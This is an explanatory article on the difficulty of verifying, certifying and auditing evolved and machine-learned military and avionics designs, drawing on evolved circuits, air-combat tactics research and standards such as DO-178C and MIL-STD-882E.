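# Verifying and auditing evolved military systems whose designs nobody can explain

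## How evolutionary search produces designs without explanations

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that searches for a design by starting with a set of random candidates, scoring each one, dropping the poor scorers and making new candidates by copying the good ones with changes. Artificial intelligence researchers have used such methods since the 1960s on problems in finance, manufacturing and biochemistry, according to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004). In the 1990s engineers began to evolve electronic circuits this way, and military laboratories applied the same technique to air combat. The resulting designs work in the sense that they score well, but they come without an explanation of why they work, because nobody reasoned about their inner workings at any stage.

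In *Designer chips*, Rudall (1998) credited Inman Harvey, a researcher in evolutionary robotics at the University of Sussex, with asking how acceptable a safety-critical component is if it evolved and nobody knows how it works. Harvey's colleague Adrian Thompson had just evolved circuits that he could not explain. The reply at the time was that people already rely on conventionally designed systems that nobody can prove will work under all conditions, and that evolved devices would be rigorously tested. This is true as far as it goes, but it compares evolved and conventional systems only on proof. When a conventional system fails, investigators can also consult its drawings, its calculations and the stated purpose of each part, none of which exist for an evolved component.

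Jason Lohn, who led the Evolvable Systems Group at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon that some electrical engineers want only a black box that does what they asked, while others need to understand what is inside. He said he could do little for the second group because "a lot of times, we don't know what's in there."

### The loop and the record it leaves

Human designers handle a complex system by dividing it into parts that interact as little as possible, then working on one part at a time. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands point out in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* that evolution needs neither this division nor the rigorous analysis that normally comes before it. It needs a fitness function, which is a formula that scores a candidate's behaviour, and many trials. Dividing a system into parts forces the designer to decide what each part is for, and much of the ordinary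 engineering file records those decisions. When a system evolves without this division, nobody makes those decisions, so there is no record of them.

The procedure begins with an encoding, a way of writing any candidate design as a string of symbols. Sekanina's *Evolutionary hardware design* describes a circuit encoding that uses three integers for each two-input logic gate, two for the sources of its inputs and one for its function. The program generates a population of random strings, builds or simulates the circuit each string describes, and scores it by comparing its outputs on test inputs with the desired outputs. Strings with high scores are more likely to become parents. Recombination joins pieces of two parents, and mutation changes a symbol at random. The program scores the new strings in the same way and repeats the cycle until a candidate reaches a perfect score or the allotted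 number of generations runs out.

In a small invented example, an aircraft carries two redundant sensors and needs a circuit that switches on a warning light when they disagree. The circuit has three gates. Gates 1 and 2 each receive both sensor signals, and gate 3 combines their outputs. Each gate is an AND (written 0), an OR (1), a NAND (2) or a NOR (3). An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and NAND and NOR gates output the opposite of AND and OR. A string of three digits therefore describes a whole circuit, and there are 64 possible circuits. The output should be 0, 1, 1, 0 for the sensor readings 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a circuit's score is the number of these four cases it gets right. In each generation, the two best strings become parents, and the best one also stays in the population.

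| Generation | String | Origin | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | random | 0111 | 3 |
| 1 | 021 | random | 1111 | 2 |
| 1 | 323 | random | 0001 | 1 |
| 1 | 031 | random | 1001 | 0 |
| 2 | 110 | kept | 0111 | 3 |
| 2 | 121 | first digit of 110, rest of 021 | 1111 | 2 |
| 2 | 010 | first digit of 021, rest of 110 | 0001 | 1 |
| 2 | 112 | 110 with its last digit mutated | 1000 | 1 |
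| 3 | 110 | kept | 0111 | 3 |
| 3 | 111 | first two digits of 110, last of 121 | 0111 | 3 |
| 3 | 120 | first two digits of 121, last of 110 | 0110 | 4 |
| 3 | 310 | 110 with its first digit mutated | 0000 | 2 |

String 120 gets all four cases right and the run stops. An engineer can work out afterwards why the circuit is correct. The OR gate detects that at least one sensor is on, the NAND gate detects that they are not both on, and the AND gate requires both conditions. The table contains none of this reasoning, although it is the complete record of how the circuit came about. The NAND gate, on which the circuit depends, came from string 021, which left the warning light on permanently and scored 2 because a permanent light is right in half the cases. The gate therefore survived for a reason unrelated to its function in the final circuit. String 033 would also have scored 4, with different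 gates, and a run with other random numbers might have stopped there. The record would not have justified that choice either.

Explaining a three-gate circuit takes a minute. Larger circuits are harder to explain, and the usual scoring formulas don't reward legible designs. In Sekanina's formula for small circuits, the score is *b*, the number of correct output bits, until every bit is right. It then becomes *b* plus the number of unused gates. Legibility doesn't affect the score, so any trick that saves a gate in a correct circuit raises it, however obscure the trick is.

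The score also becomes a weaker guarantee as designs grow. Each added input doubles the number of input combinations, so scoring a design on every combination is practical only for small circuits; Sekanina's examples are multipliers with up to eight inputs. For filters, classifiers and predictors, the engineer scores candidates on a sample of inputs and must then check the winner on inputs not used in the search. Most military tasks also require sampling, because nobody can list every engagement an aircraft might meet.

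### Learned designs

Training a neural network also produces designs without explanations, but by a different method. A network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units whose joint behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often millions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. The program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. An evolutionary algorithm does not calculate a direction; it uses only the fact that one complete candidate outscored another. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, a numerical reward takes the place of the examples. The result of training is a learned design rather than an evolved one, though the distinction is less clear when an evolutionary algorithm sets a network's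 weights. In either case, an inspector can print out every number in the result. Each weight has its value because that value helped to lower an error or raise a reward. The training log lists those errors or rewards and, like the table above, contains no reasons for the design.

### Opaque, complicated and secret

A design is opaque when people can inspect all of it and still cannot explain how it works. A jet engine is complicated but not opaque. It has thousands of parts, and perhaps no single person could describe them all, but its manufacturer can say what each is for. Even a small circuit can be opaque. Paul Layzell and Jon Bird at Sussex evolved oscillators, circuits that produce a steady alternating signal, from a handful of transistors. In a 2002 paper that Salon quoted, they wrote that it had proved difficult to establish exactly how the circuits worked. Swapping the transistors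 for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30 percent.

Secrecy is also different from opacity. Somebody can explain how a classified radar works, so an inspector with the right clearance can get that explanation. Clearance does not help with an evolved circuit that its own makers do not understand. A military system can be secret, complicated and opaque at once, and an outsider may then find it hard to tell which of these prevents them from understanding it.

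Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. For example, a team might show, by tests or proof, that a drone's autopilot will not let the aircraft descend below a stated altitude. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a system is safe enough for a stated use, as when a military airworthiness authority permits a type of drone to fly over populated areas. An audit is an independent check, based on records and evidence, of how people made, approved and used a system. After a missile has hit the wrong target, auditors would want to establish which software version it carried, who approved that version and which test results the approval was based on.

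Validation means showing that the requirements and the system serve the intended use, and it needs a separate kind of evidence. Toubman (2020), in *Calculated Moves*, gives a military example from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, where he used machine learning to generate the behaviour of enemy aircraft in flight simulators for fighter pilots. Winning simulated fights would not alone have made these opponents useful for training, so Toubman ran human-in-the-loop simulations, collected assessments of the opponents' behaviour and tested statistically whether the machine-generated models were equivalent to a baseline set.

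Evolutionary search makes validation especially hard, because the fitness function is itself a requirement and candidates can satisfy it in ways that nobody intended. One of the Sussex oscillators produced its steady signal by acting as a radio, picking up the hum from a nearby computer and passing it on to the measuring instrument. It met the requirement as measured, but would have stopped working as soon as somebody moved the computer.

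### Evolved tactics for air combat

The military work began with problems small enough for a laboratory computer. *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition* (Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz, 1990), from the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes the evolution of rules for a simulated plane evading a missile. The missile was faster than the plane but less agile. It lost speed as it turned, and below a certain speed it fell out of the sky. The rules used six sensor readings, including the missile's range, bearing and speed, to choose one of nine turning rates. A plan earned 1,000 points if the plane escaped and 10*t* points if the missile hit it *t* seconds after detection, so a failed plan earned between 10 and 200 points. The sensors could produce more than 25 million combinations of readings, far too many for anyone to prescribe a response to each.

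Under the paper's sample rule, the plane should turn at 90 degrees if its last turning rate was between 0 and 45 degrees, 4 to 14 seconds have passed since detection, the missile is 500 to 1,400 units away, and the missile's heading and speed lie within given bounds. The rule is easy to read, but the only support for choosing 90 degrees over 135 is its strength of 750, a prediction of its usefulness that the program derives from past payoffs. One rule is also not enough to predict what the plane will do, because its behaviour depends on the whole set. The program picks out the rules that match the most sensor readings, even if none matches all of them, and then draws an action at random with probabilities that depend on the rules' strengths.

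The best-known military case came from a related technique, the learning classifier system, which holds a population of if-then rules called classifiers. In the traditional version, each condition is a pattern of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches either digit. The system finds the rules whose conditions match the current situation, chooses one of the actions they specify, and strengthens or weakens the rules behind that action according to the outcome. A genetic algorithm, the kind of evolutionary algorithm that works on coded strings like those in the table, then breeds new rules from strong ones. Brownlee's *Clever Algorithms* therefore classes the method as both an evolutionary algorithm and a form of reinforcement learning. Grefenstette and his colleagues bred complete plans rather than individual rules.

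In *Classifier systems in combat*, Smith, Dike and colleagues (2000) applied such a system to the X-31, an experimental fighter built to manoeuvre beyond the stall, the point at which a wing meets the air too steeply to keep its normal lift. The X-31 stayed under control there by directing its engine exhaust. Its most famous move was the Herbst manoeuvre, in which the pilot uses the whole airframe as a brake, rolls quickly and accelerates away in the opposite direction. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *April 29, 1993* records the first one, a 180-degree turn within a radius of 475 feet, and NASA estimated that such turning ability could cut a fighter's turning time by 30 percent. This kind of flight suited a blind search because few pilots had experience of it and experts had little established doctrine to write down as rules.

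The search took place in a digital simulation of combat between two aircraft. In the early experiments, the X-31 learned while its opponent, a conventional fighter, followed a fixed strategy. The system found manoeuvres that exploited flight beyond the stall, and test pilots judged them favourably. Their judgement carries some weight because they knew what a fighter can do and had not helped produce the rules. But the manoeuvres were simulated and could be no better than the simulation's model of flight beyond the stall, which was still being explored at the time. The pilots also objected that an opponent that never changes its strategy is a poor test.

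Smith and colleagues answered the objection by letting both aircraft learn. Each side developed interesting strategies, but the scores became hard to interpret, a problem known as the red queen effect after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Suppose one aircraft wins half its fights in generation 10 and still wins half in generation 100. Both sides may have improved greatly, or neither may have improved at all. A rising score may mean only that the opponent has got worse. Scores against a fixed opponent measured progress against that opponent, but once both sides adapt, measuring progress requires further tests against outside opponents. The team returned to the subject in *Two-Sided, Genetics-Based Learning to Discover Novel Fighter Combat Maneuvers* (Smith, Dike and colleagues, 2001).

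The project's members counted its modest aim among the main reasons for its success. The system only had to discover new tactics and never had to control an aircraft in real time. A pilot can study an evolved manoeuvre, work out why it succeeds and decide whether to fly it, so the pilot supplies the explanation that the search did not. Nobody needs to certify the rules that produced the manoeuvre. The question Harvey raised in 1998 becomes pressing when the evolved rules themselves, or an evolved circuit, go into the aircraft.

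### Other military uses, and what is in service

Most of the other published cases also concern air combat. *Towards Adaptive Training of Agent-based Sparring Partners for Fighter Pilots* (2016) cites work by Mulgund and colleagues, who used genetic algorithms to optimise combat tactics from 1998 onwards. *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2021) cites an evolutionary algorithm for evasive manoeuvres by combat drones, and a genetic algorithm that works with deep learning to assign weapons to targets.

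Training is the other recurring purpose. Harrison, Worden and colleagues at Lockheed Martin turned to evolved programs and classifier systems because simulated enemies tended to do similar things at similar times in every exercise (*Adaptive Artificial Enemy for Embedded Simulation*, 2010). ALPHA, a combat program with evolved fuzzy-logic rules, also started as an attempt to provide better simulated adversaries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL-Funded AI Beats Fighter Pilots in Simulated Dogfights*. In a simulator, a bad decision by an opaque design spoils an exercise but harms nobody.

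Derek Linden of JEM Engineering, an antenna firm in Maryland, told Salon that he had used evolutionary design to build antennas for military contractors. His team ran promising designs through a second, more accurate simulator, then built and tested those that passed. NASA's evolved satellite antenna is a civilian example.

As of 2026 there is little public evidence that any evolved design is in military service. The combat projects described here stopped at simulation, and Salon's account of Linden's antennas names no aircraft, ship or vehicle that carries one. Classified programmes may still contain examples, and a contractor who used a genetic algorithm to design a component has no particular need to announce it.

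Air-combat researchers have meanwhile turned towards learned designs. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (2023) and *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both cite the classifier-system papers on fighter manoeuvres, but use reinforcement learning to train their agents. Such agents have already flown. Lockheed Martin disclosed in February 2026 that, in a project called Have Remy, AI agents on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, had performed missile evasion, the problem the Naval Research Laboratory worked on in 1990. Training took hours and drew on billions of simulated missions, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026), and Aerospace America reported that the company had developed dozens of agents for the first phase. *Training Environment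 for High Performance* (2025) describes a further step, the VENOM programme, which plans to use F-16s in operational configuration as test beds for learned agents. Both projects are experiments rather than operational service.

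## What conventional certification requires and what an evolved design lacks

Even when airliner software works, aviation authorities expect a chain of documents before they approve it. The chain links each hazard the software could cause to the requirements meant to prevent it, the lines of code that meet those requirements, and the tests that check them. The main guide is DO-178C, a standard from RTCA, a US aviation standards association. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain that such standards have no legal force. Authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration recognise them as an acceptable way to show compliance, and agree with each applicant which ones to use. A company with an unusual design may propose another route, but it must persuade the authority to accept it.

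According to *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024), the whole certification process assumes that humans designed the system with good intentions. An evolutionary search has no intentions, and most of the difficulties described here follow from that.

### From a hazard to tested code

Certification starts with the aircraft. Engineers list its functions, ask how each could fail and how bad the result would be, and assign a level from A, for catastrophic failures, down to E, for failures with no effect on safety. Levels closer to A require more evidence and lower failure rates. The same program can need different levels for different uses. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, built a neural network that finds airport signs in camera images. If it only helps to read signs aloud to a pilot who can see them anyway, level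 D is enough. A version that can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign needs level C, and one that guides an aircraft with no pilot needs B or A.

An invented requirement for a jet's flight computer shows the remaining steps: "Above 250 knots, the computer shall not command more than 10 degrees of elevator in either direction." The elevator is the surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, and on this aircraft a larger deflection at high speed could break the tail. The function is therefore level A. The team next writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to work from without asking anything further. The limit shall be 10 degrees above 250 knots and 25 degrees otherwise. If a command exceeds the limit in either direction, the computer shall replace it with the limit. The programmer then writes four lines:

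```
1  limit = 25
2  if airspeed > 250: limit = 10
3  if command > limit: command = limit
4  if command < -limit: command = -limit
```

Lines 1 and 2 implement the first low-level requirement, and lines 3 and 4 implement the second. Traceability is a documented link from each requirement to the code that meets it, the tests of that code and their results. Testers write test cases from the requirements. For example, one case checks that a command of 18 degrees at 300 knots produces an output of 10 degrees.

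The team then measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercise. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. If all the test commands pitched the nose the same way, the coverage report would show that the replacement in line 4 had never run, and the testers would add a test case that runs it.

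Suppose the report also shows that no test reached a fifth line, `if ground_test: limit = 40`. A programmer added it to exercise the elevator in the hangar and forgot about it. Since no requirement mentions a ground test, the team either deletes the line or writes the missing requirement and tests the line against it. Much of the value of measuring coverage comes from finding code that no requirement calls for.

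A companion standard, DO-254, applies to electronic hardware such as programmable chips. Dmitriev and colleagues describe its principles as fundamentally the same, so an evolved circuit faces the same obstacles as an evolved program.

### The same requirement in a controller that nobody wrote

Now suppose a neural network takes over pitch control, including the job of those four lines. It receives the airspeed, pitch angle, pitch rate and the pilot's stick position, and outputs an elevator command. Reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm has set its weights. The hazard has not changed, so the function is still level A.

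| Step | Hand-written limiter | Evolved or learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Set the level from the hazard | Level A | Level A |
| State the high-level requirement | Done | Done |
| Write low-level requirements | Two | Cannot be done |
| Trace each requirement to code | Lines 1 to 4 | Cannot be done |
| Test against the requirement | Done | Possible, on a sample of flight conditions |
| Measure structural coverage | Finds untested code | Gives a figure without meaning |
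| Remove code that serves no requirement | Hangar line deleted | Cannot be done |

Engineers can still refine a system's requirements into requirements on the network as a whole. Dmitriev and colleagues turned a requirement to recognise signs within 75 metres into a requirement that the network recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high. They also allotted the network 100 of the 500 milliseconds the whole system had to respond. They could not go further and set requirements for parts of the network, because nobody had decided what any part should compute.

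They treated the training images as the requirements and reviewed them for accuracy and consistency. They argue that this satisfies DO-178C at level D, where the evidence is mainly tests, and that higher levels need further measures. Images are weak requirements, though, because each one specifies the right answer only for itself. The final synthetic set had 500 images, of which 55 percent were used for training. An evolved controller may lack even requirements of this kind, because the search can score a whole simulated flight without defining the right command at any given moment.

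Durand and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can trace a requirement to a learned parameter. First, a model may have millions of parameters, and different subsets are active for different inputs, so an engineer cannot follow the effect of one. Second, the values come from data, whereas those in a conventional yaw controller come from physics or a requirement. Third, some models form intermediate representations that people cannot interpret. A small evolved controller with a few dozen numbers might avoid the first and third problems, which depend on size, but nobody would have chosen any of its numbers to meet a requirement. If the design is simple enough to explain, an engineer can work out afterwards what a part does and link it to a requirement, as with the NAND gate in the three-gate warning circuit.

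Code coverage is also a poor measure of how well a network has been tested. The code that runs a network is typically a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a single test can execute every line of it. Testers can therefore reach 100 percent statement coverage while learning almost nothing about whether the command stays within 10 degrees at 300 knots. Coverage is a little more informative for evolved if-then rules, because a tester can see which rules have fired. But if a rule has never fired, the tester has no requirement to judge it by. It may be left over from an early generation, or it may save the aircraft in a rare situation.

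In practice an engineer would put the four lines back between the network and the elevator. This restores traceability for the 10-degree limit, which concerns only the size of an output. It does not help with a requirement that the aircraft recover from a spin, which no simple cap on the command will achieve.

### What the US military standard asks for

MIL-STD-882E covers all the hazards of a US military system, from explosives to software. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) is the original text, and the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended edition. The 2012 text defines four categories of mishap severity. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and a critical one could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal mishap could make someone miss a day's work or do $100,000 of damage, and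 a negligible one would do less harm.

For most hazards, engineers combine severity with probability. For software the standard replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. Software is *autonomous* if it controls dangerous hardware and nothing else can step in to prevent a mishap. It is *semi-autonomous* if an independent safety mechanism has time to intervene, and *redundant fault tolerant* if something else must complete its commands and several independent protections stand behind it. *Influential* software only informs an operator, who does not have to act on the information to avoid a mishap. Control and severity together give a criticality index:

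| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, meaning how much analysis and testing the developers must do. At index 5 they don't have to do any safety work, and at index 4 they only have to run safety tests. At index 3 they must test in more depth and also analyse the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code.

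An evolved program that only advises a pilot has an index of 3 at worst, so its developers do not have to analyse its design or code. The elevator controller has an index of 1, so its developers must analyse the code, but they cannot tell from reading the weights whether the limit holds. The same matrix applies to an evolved circuit on a programmable chip, because the standard's definition of software includes complex programmable logic devices.

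Under MIL-STD-882E, an opaque controller could enter service without anybody having explained it, provided that the right official accepted the risk. If the work for index 1 is incomplete, the program manager is told that the software's contribution to system risk is "high", and must record a decision either to pay for the work or to prepare a formal risk assessment for acceptance. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a high risk. An auditor would at least find a record of the program manager's decision. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard does little to define specific mitigation strategies for different levels of risk.

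### The score and the intention behind it

Traceability links a design to its requirements, but an evolutionary search works only from a fitness function. Anything the engineers wanted but left out of that function has no effect on the result. The Sussex oscillator that worked as a radio shows how much a fitness function can leave out.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe the experiment. Layzell wanted a circuit of ten transistors that would oscillate at 25 kilohertz without a capacitor, the component that normally helps to set the timing. A computer connected the transistors through programmable switches, so each candidate was a physical circuit, and measured the output 20 times over 2 milliseconds. For any average frequency *f* above 60 hertz, the score was

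*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − *f*|)

where *a* is the average amplitude of the output, *k* is a constant, and *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured. The fraction rewards a steady frequency and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target. A perfectly steady signal at 25 kilohertz scores *a* + 25,000*k*, and a steady signal at 20 kilohertz scores *a* + 20,000*k*. At 60 hertz or below, the score was *a* alone.

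Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. These were the radios, and the signals they amplified were apparently stable enough over the 2 milliseconds of measurement to score well. The tracks of the printed circuit board served as an aerial. They were connected to an open switch whose resistance was so high that many of the circuits that did not oscillate also responded to a hand held near them. The formula did not include the signal's source or duration, both of which an engineer who asked for an oscillator would have taken for granted.

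The weakness in the formula was partly deliberate. In preliminary experiments, Layzell had rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of actual oscillation, and the search failed because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates. He therefore gave credit for amplitude even when the output was noise, so that early candidates had something to improve. This let real oscillators evolve, but it also rewarded amplifiers. Unlike a written requirement, which only has to describe the desired result, a fitness function must also give credit to candidates that are far from it, so it may reward behavior that nobody wants in the final design.

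Other circuits came to depend on objects in the laboratory. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some oscillated until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the computer set up such a circuit again, the circuit ran with the iron on or off, but it failed if the switches closed in a different order than before.

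Evolving in a simulator would have prevented all this, since a simulator contains only the effects that its programmers put in. Bird and Layzell use this point to argue that simulation cannot produce new kinds of sensor. But a search can exploit a simulator's errors instead. Suppose the team evolves the elevator controller in a simulator that silently limits every command to 10 degrees at speeds above 250 knots, because its programmer assumed that the flight computer would respect that limit. The fitness function rewards quick response to the stick. One candidate commands 9 degrees and eases off as the nose comes round. Another commands 40 degrees one way and then 40 degrees the other. The simulator turns these into two sharp movements of 10 degrees, the fastest response available, so the second candidate wins. On the real aircraft, the elevator moves to its mechanical stop and the tail breaks.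 Because the simulator hid every violation of the 10-degree requirement, the search never penalized them, and more tests in the same simulator would only confirm the high score.

### Whether the paperwork was ever worth much

Harvey's question in 1998 drew the reply that nobody can prove conventional systems safe either, and that reply also applies to code that has been through this process. The Department of Defense largely concedes this. In its standard, it calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and claims only that the prescribed analysis and testing will increase confidence. Enough testing of an opaque design might increase confidence just as much.

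Durand and colleagues make this case for learned systems. They would leave the model unexplained, freeze it, and have a separate team measure its performance on data the developers have never seen, much as engineers qualify hardware by testing it. As a safeguard, they would keep conventionally certified software around the model to monitor and bound its output. Durand and Dubois worked for Xwing, a company with an interest in approval for autonomous flight.

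The comparison with hardware suits some designs better than others, because an engineer can learn about one part by testing another only if the two behave alike. Copies of a frozen network behave alike if the computers that run them do the same arithmetic. Swapping transistors showed that the evolved oscillators did not behave alike.

Engineers who know how a design works also know what to test. In a conventional oscillator, a resistor and a capacitor set the timing, so an engineer knows to check what happens when either drifts from its nominal value. Nobody planning tests for Layzell's circuits would have thought to include a soldering iron on another bench or the order in which the switches close. The researchers found these dependencies because they were working in the room where the circuits had evolved. A test team elsewhere might have seen only that a circuit sometimes failed.

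Process evidence falls short of proof. An oscilloscope exposed the radios without any traceability document, and traceability offers no protection when the requirement itself is wrong. If the requirement for the elevator limiter had wrongly specified 30 degrees, the programmer would have implemented that limit just as faithfully. But this does not mean test scores can replace process evidence, because the process also deals with parts that nobody asked for. Luettig and colleagues describe a framework, developed by a working group with NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration, that requires three properties. One is "innocuity": any part of the system that its intended behaviour does not need must have no unacceptable effect. Deleting the hangar line removes any effect that line could have. With an evolved design, testers cannot tell which parts are unneeded, so they can report only that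 the whole did no harm in the cases they tried.

### How often developers face certification

Many autonomous systems may never go through certification. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous survey of people who had worked on autonomous systems or on model-based software. Of the 41 who answered the question about certification, 24 percent, or about ten people, had worked on a system that went through it. Yet 45 percent of those asked about criticality said a failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects.

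The figure is rough. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts, mailing lists and conferences, and respondents could skip questions. Of the respondents, 40 percent came from space projects and 13 percent from military projects. The answers date from April to June 2019, although the paper appeared in 2025.

Opacity cannot explain most of the skipped certification. Only 12 percent of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, while 35 percent used explicit rules, which an engineer can trace by ordinary means. Most of these developers skipped certification even though their designs posed no special obstacle to it. Those whose systems did go through a certification process named NASA standards, a US guide to secure configuration or their own organisation's rules. The paper's list of their answers does not include DO-178C.

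## Taking an evolved design apart after it works

An engineer who receives an evolved design without drawings can still open it up, interfere with its parts and try to work out what they do. The best-known attempt was on a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, report that he and Paul Layzell analysed it for months and called its functioning "bizarre". They learned which parts mattered, how temperature disrupted it and why it was unlikely to go wrong after long use, but they never found out how it measured time, which was the task it had evolved to perform.

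### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuitry a computer can rearrange by writing new settings into its memory. The chip had 4,096 cells in a square grid. Each could perform a simple logic function on signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result. Thompson limited the evolutionary search to a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. No combination of bits could damage the chip, so the search could try any of them.

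The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit with a clock, which can count ticks during each wave, but Thompson supplied no clock and allowed no components outside the chip. His cells reacted within a few nanoseconds, but the waves they had to time lasted roughly 100,000 times longer, and many people thought the task was impossible.

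The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. An earlier scoring method was based only on whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1. It failed because, like Layzell's first formula for oscillators, it didn't raise the score for small improvements. Testing one candidate took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

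The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts for both tones. By generation 220, the best circuit was copying its input to its output. By generation 1,100, it held an almost steady 5 volts for the low tone but still copied the high one. By generation 2,800, it had nearly solved the problem, but with 5 volts for the high tone instead of the low one. The last stray spikes in the output disappeared at about generation 4,100. Thompson let the run continue to generation 5,000, saw no further change and took the best circuit for study.

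### Freezing the cells

Thompson first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output, then discarded everything else, which was about half of the cells and wires. He kept some connections that by ordinary logic should have made no difference, because nobody knew how the cells behaved when they fed back into one another without a clock.

Next, Thompson looked for cells that he could freeze, or "clamp". A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1 and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise, it left the cell clamped. By repeating this, Thompson found the largest set of cells that he could clamp together without lowering the score, which left 32 working cells.

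The program made mistakes in the top-left corner. Some cells there had so little influence that freezing one made no measurable difference, but freezing all of them made the circuit noticeably worse. Thompson had to finish the job by hand, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case a rare spike appeared.

Clamping can mislead testers even in the three-gate warning circuit, which switches on a light when two sensors disagree. If a tester fixes its OR gate at 1, the light comes on wrongly when both sensors read 0, but the circuit still gives the right answer in the other three cases. A tester who never tries two zeros will conclude that the OR gate does nothing. This mistake is much easier to make with a controller that has millions of possible inputs, where a part that seems to do nothing may be the one that handles an emergency.

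Some cells, shaded grey in Thompson's diagram, had no connected route to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. Freezing grey cells in the top-left corner caused only minor faults, either unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed, but freezing one in the bottom right degraded the circuit severely. Thompson suspected that the grey cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

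Popular accounts have made this stranger than it was. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) describes a chip with only 100 cells, 37 of them in use, and says that disabling any one of five unconnected cells destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. Thompson's paper gives 32 working cells on a much larger chip, and only some of the unconnected grey cells had serious effects. Damn Interesting also names magnetic fields as the most likely link, but the later analysis pointed to small changes in how long signals took to travel.

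### What the later analysis found

Thompson and Layzell began that analysis by treating the circuit as if it were an ordinary digital one. The cells of such a chip are amplifiers made of transistors. Digital designers follow rules that give each amplifier time to settle fully on or off, so they can treat it as a logic gate. Thompson's circuit broke those rules, so a logic diagram could be only partly right. The diagram was still useful because it divided the circuit into three parts. Parts A and B contained feedback loops, and part C was a loop that held the output steady.

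According to the diagram, whenever the input went high, the loops in A and B would stop and every gate in them would settle at a fixed value within about 20 nanoseconds. Thompson and Layzell then fed the circuit single pulses instead of continuous tones. It responded correctly to these too, although it had not been evolved to do so. It classified each pulse within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, based on whether the pulse had lasted about 500 microseconds, as in the low tone, or about 50, as in the high one.

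This was a puzzle. For almost the entire pulse the circuit was at rest, with nothing in it that could have been counting. They looked for hidden activity in several ways:

- They measured the power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse.
- They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no activity. The extra wiring sometimes stopped the circuit from working, so they relied on the cases in which it still told the pulses apart.
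- They built a detector on the chip for pulses too short to survive the trip to the pin. It caught none.

Two attempts to copy the circuit also failed. A digital simulation never distinguished long pulses from short ones, even when the researchers varied its delays and stray capacitances. A version built from separate chips didn't either. The timing depended on some property of the original silicon that neither copy included.

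Thompson and Layzell then used the record of the evolutionary run to go back to the first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate, yet the two had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as where a cell took a signal that it did not use. Such a log doesn't explain why a design works, but an analyst can use it to compare the last version without a behaviour to the first version with it.

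From this they reconstructed most of the mechanism. The length of the pulse leaves some physical trace in part A. When the pulse ends, part A starts to oscillate, and the trace slightly alters the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady output. They could reproduce this stage in simulation. The stage depends on precise delays in the signals leaving part A, and the grey cells lie on or beside the paths of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as freezing the grey cells on the chip.

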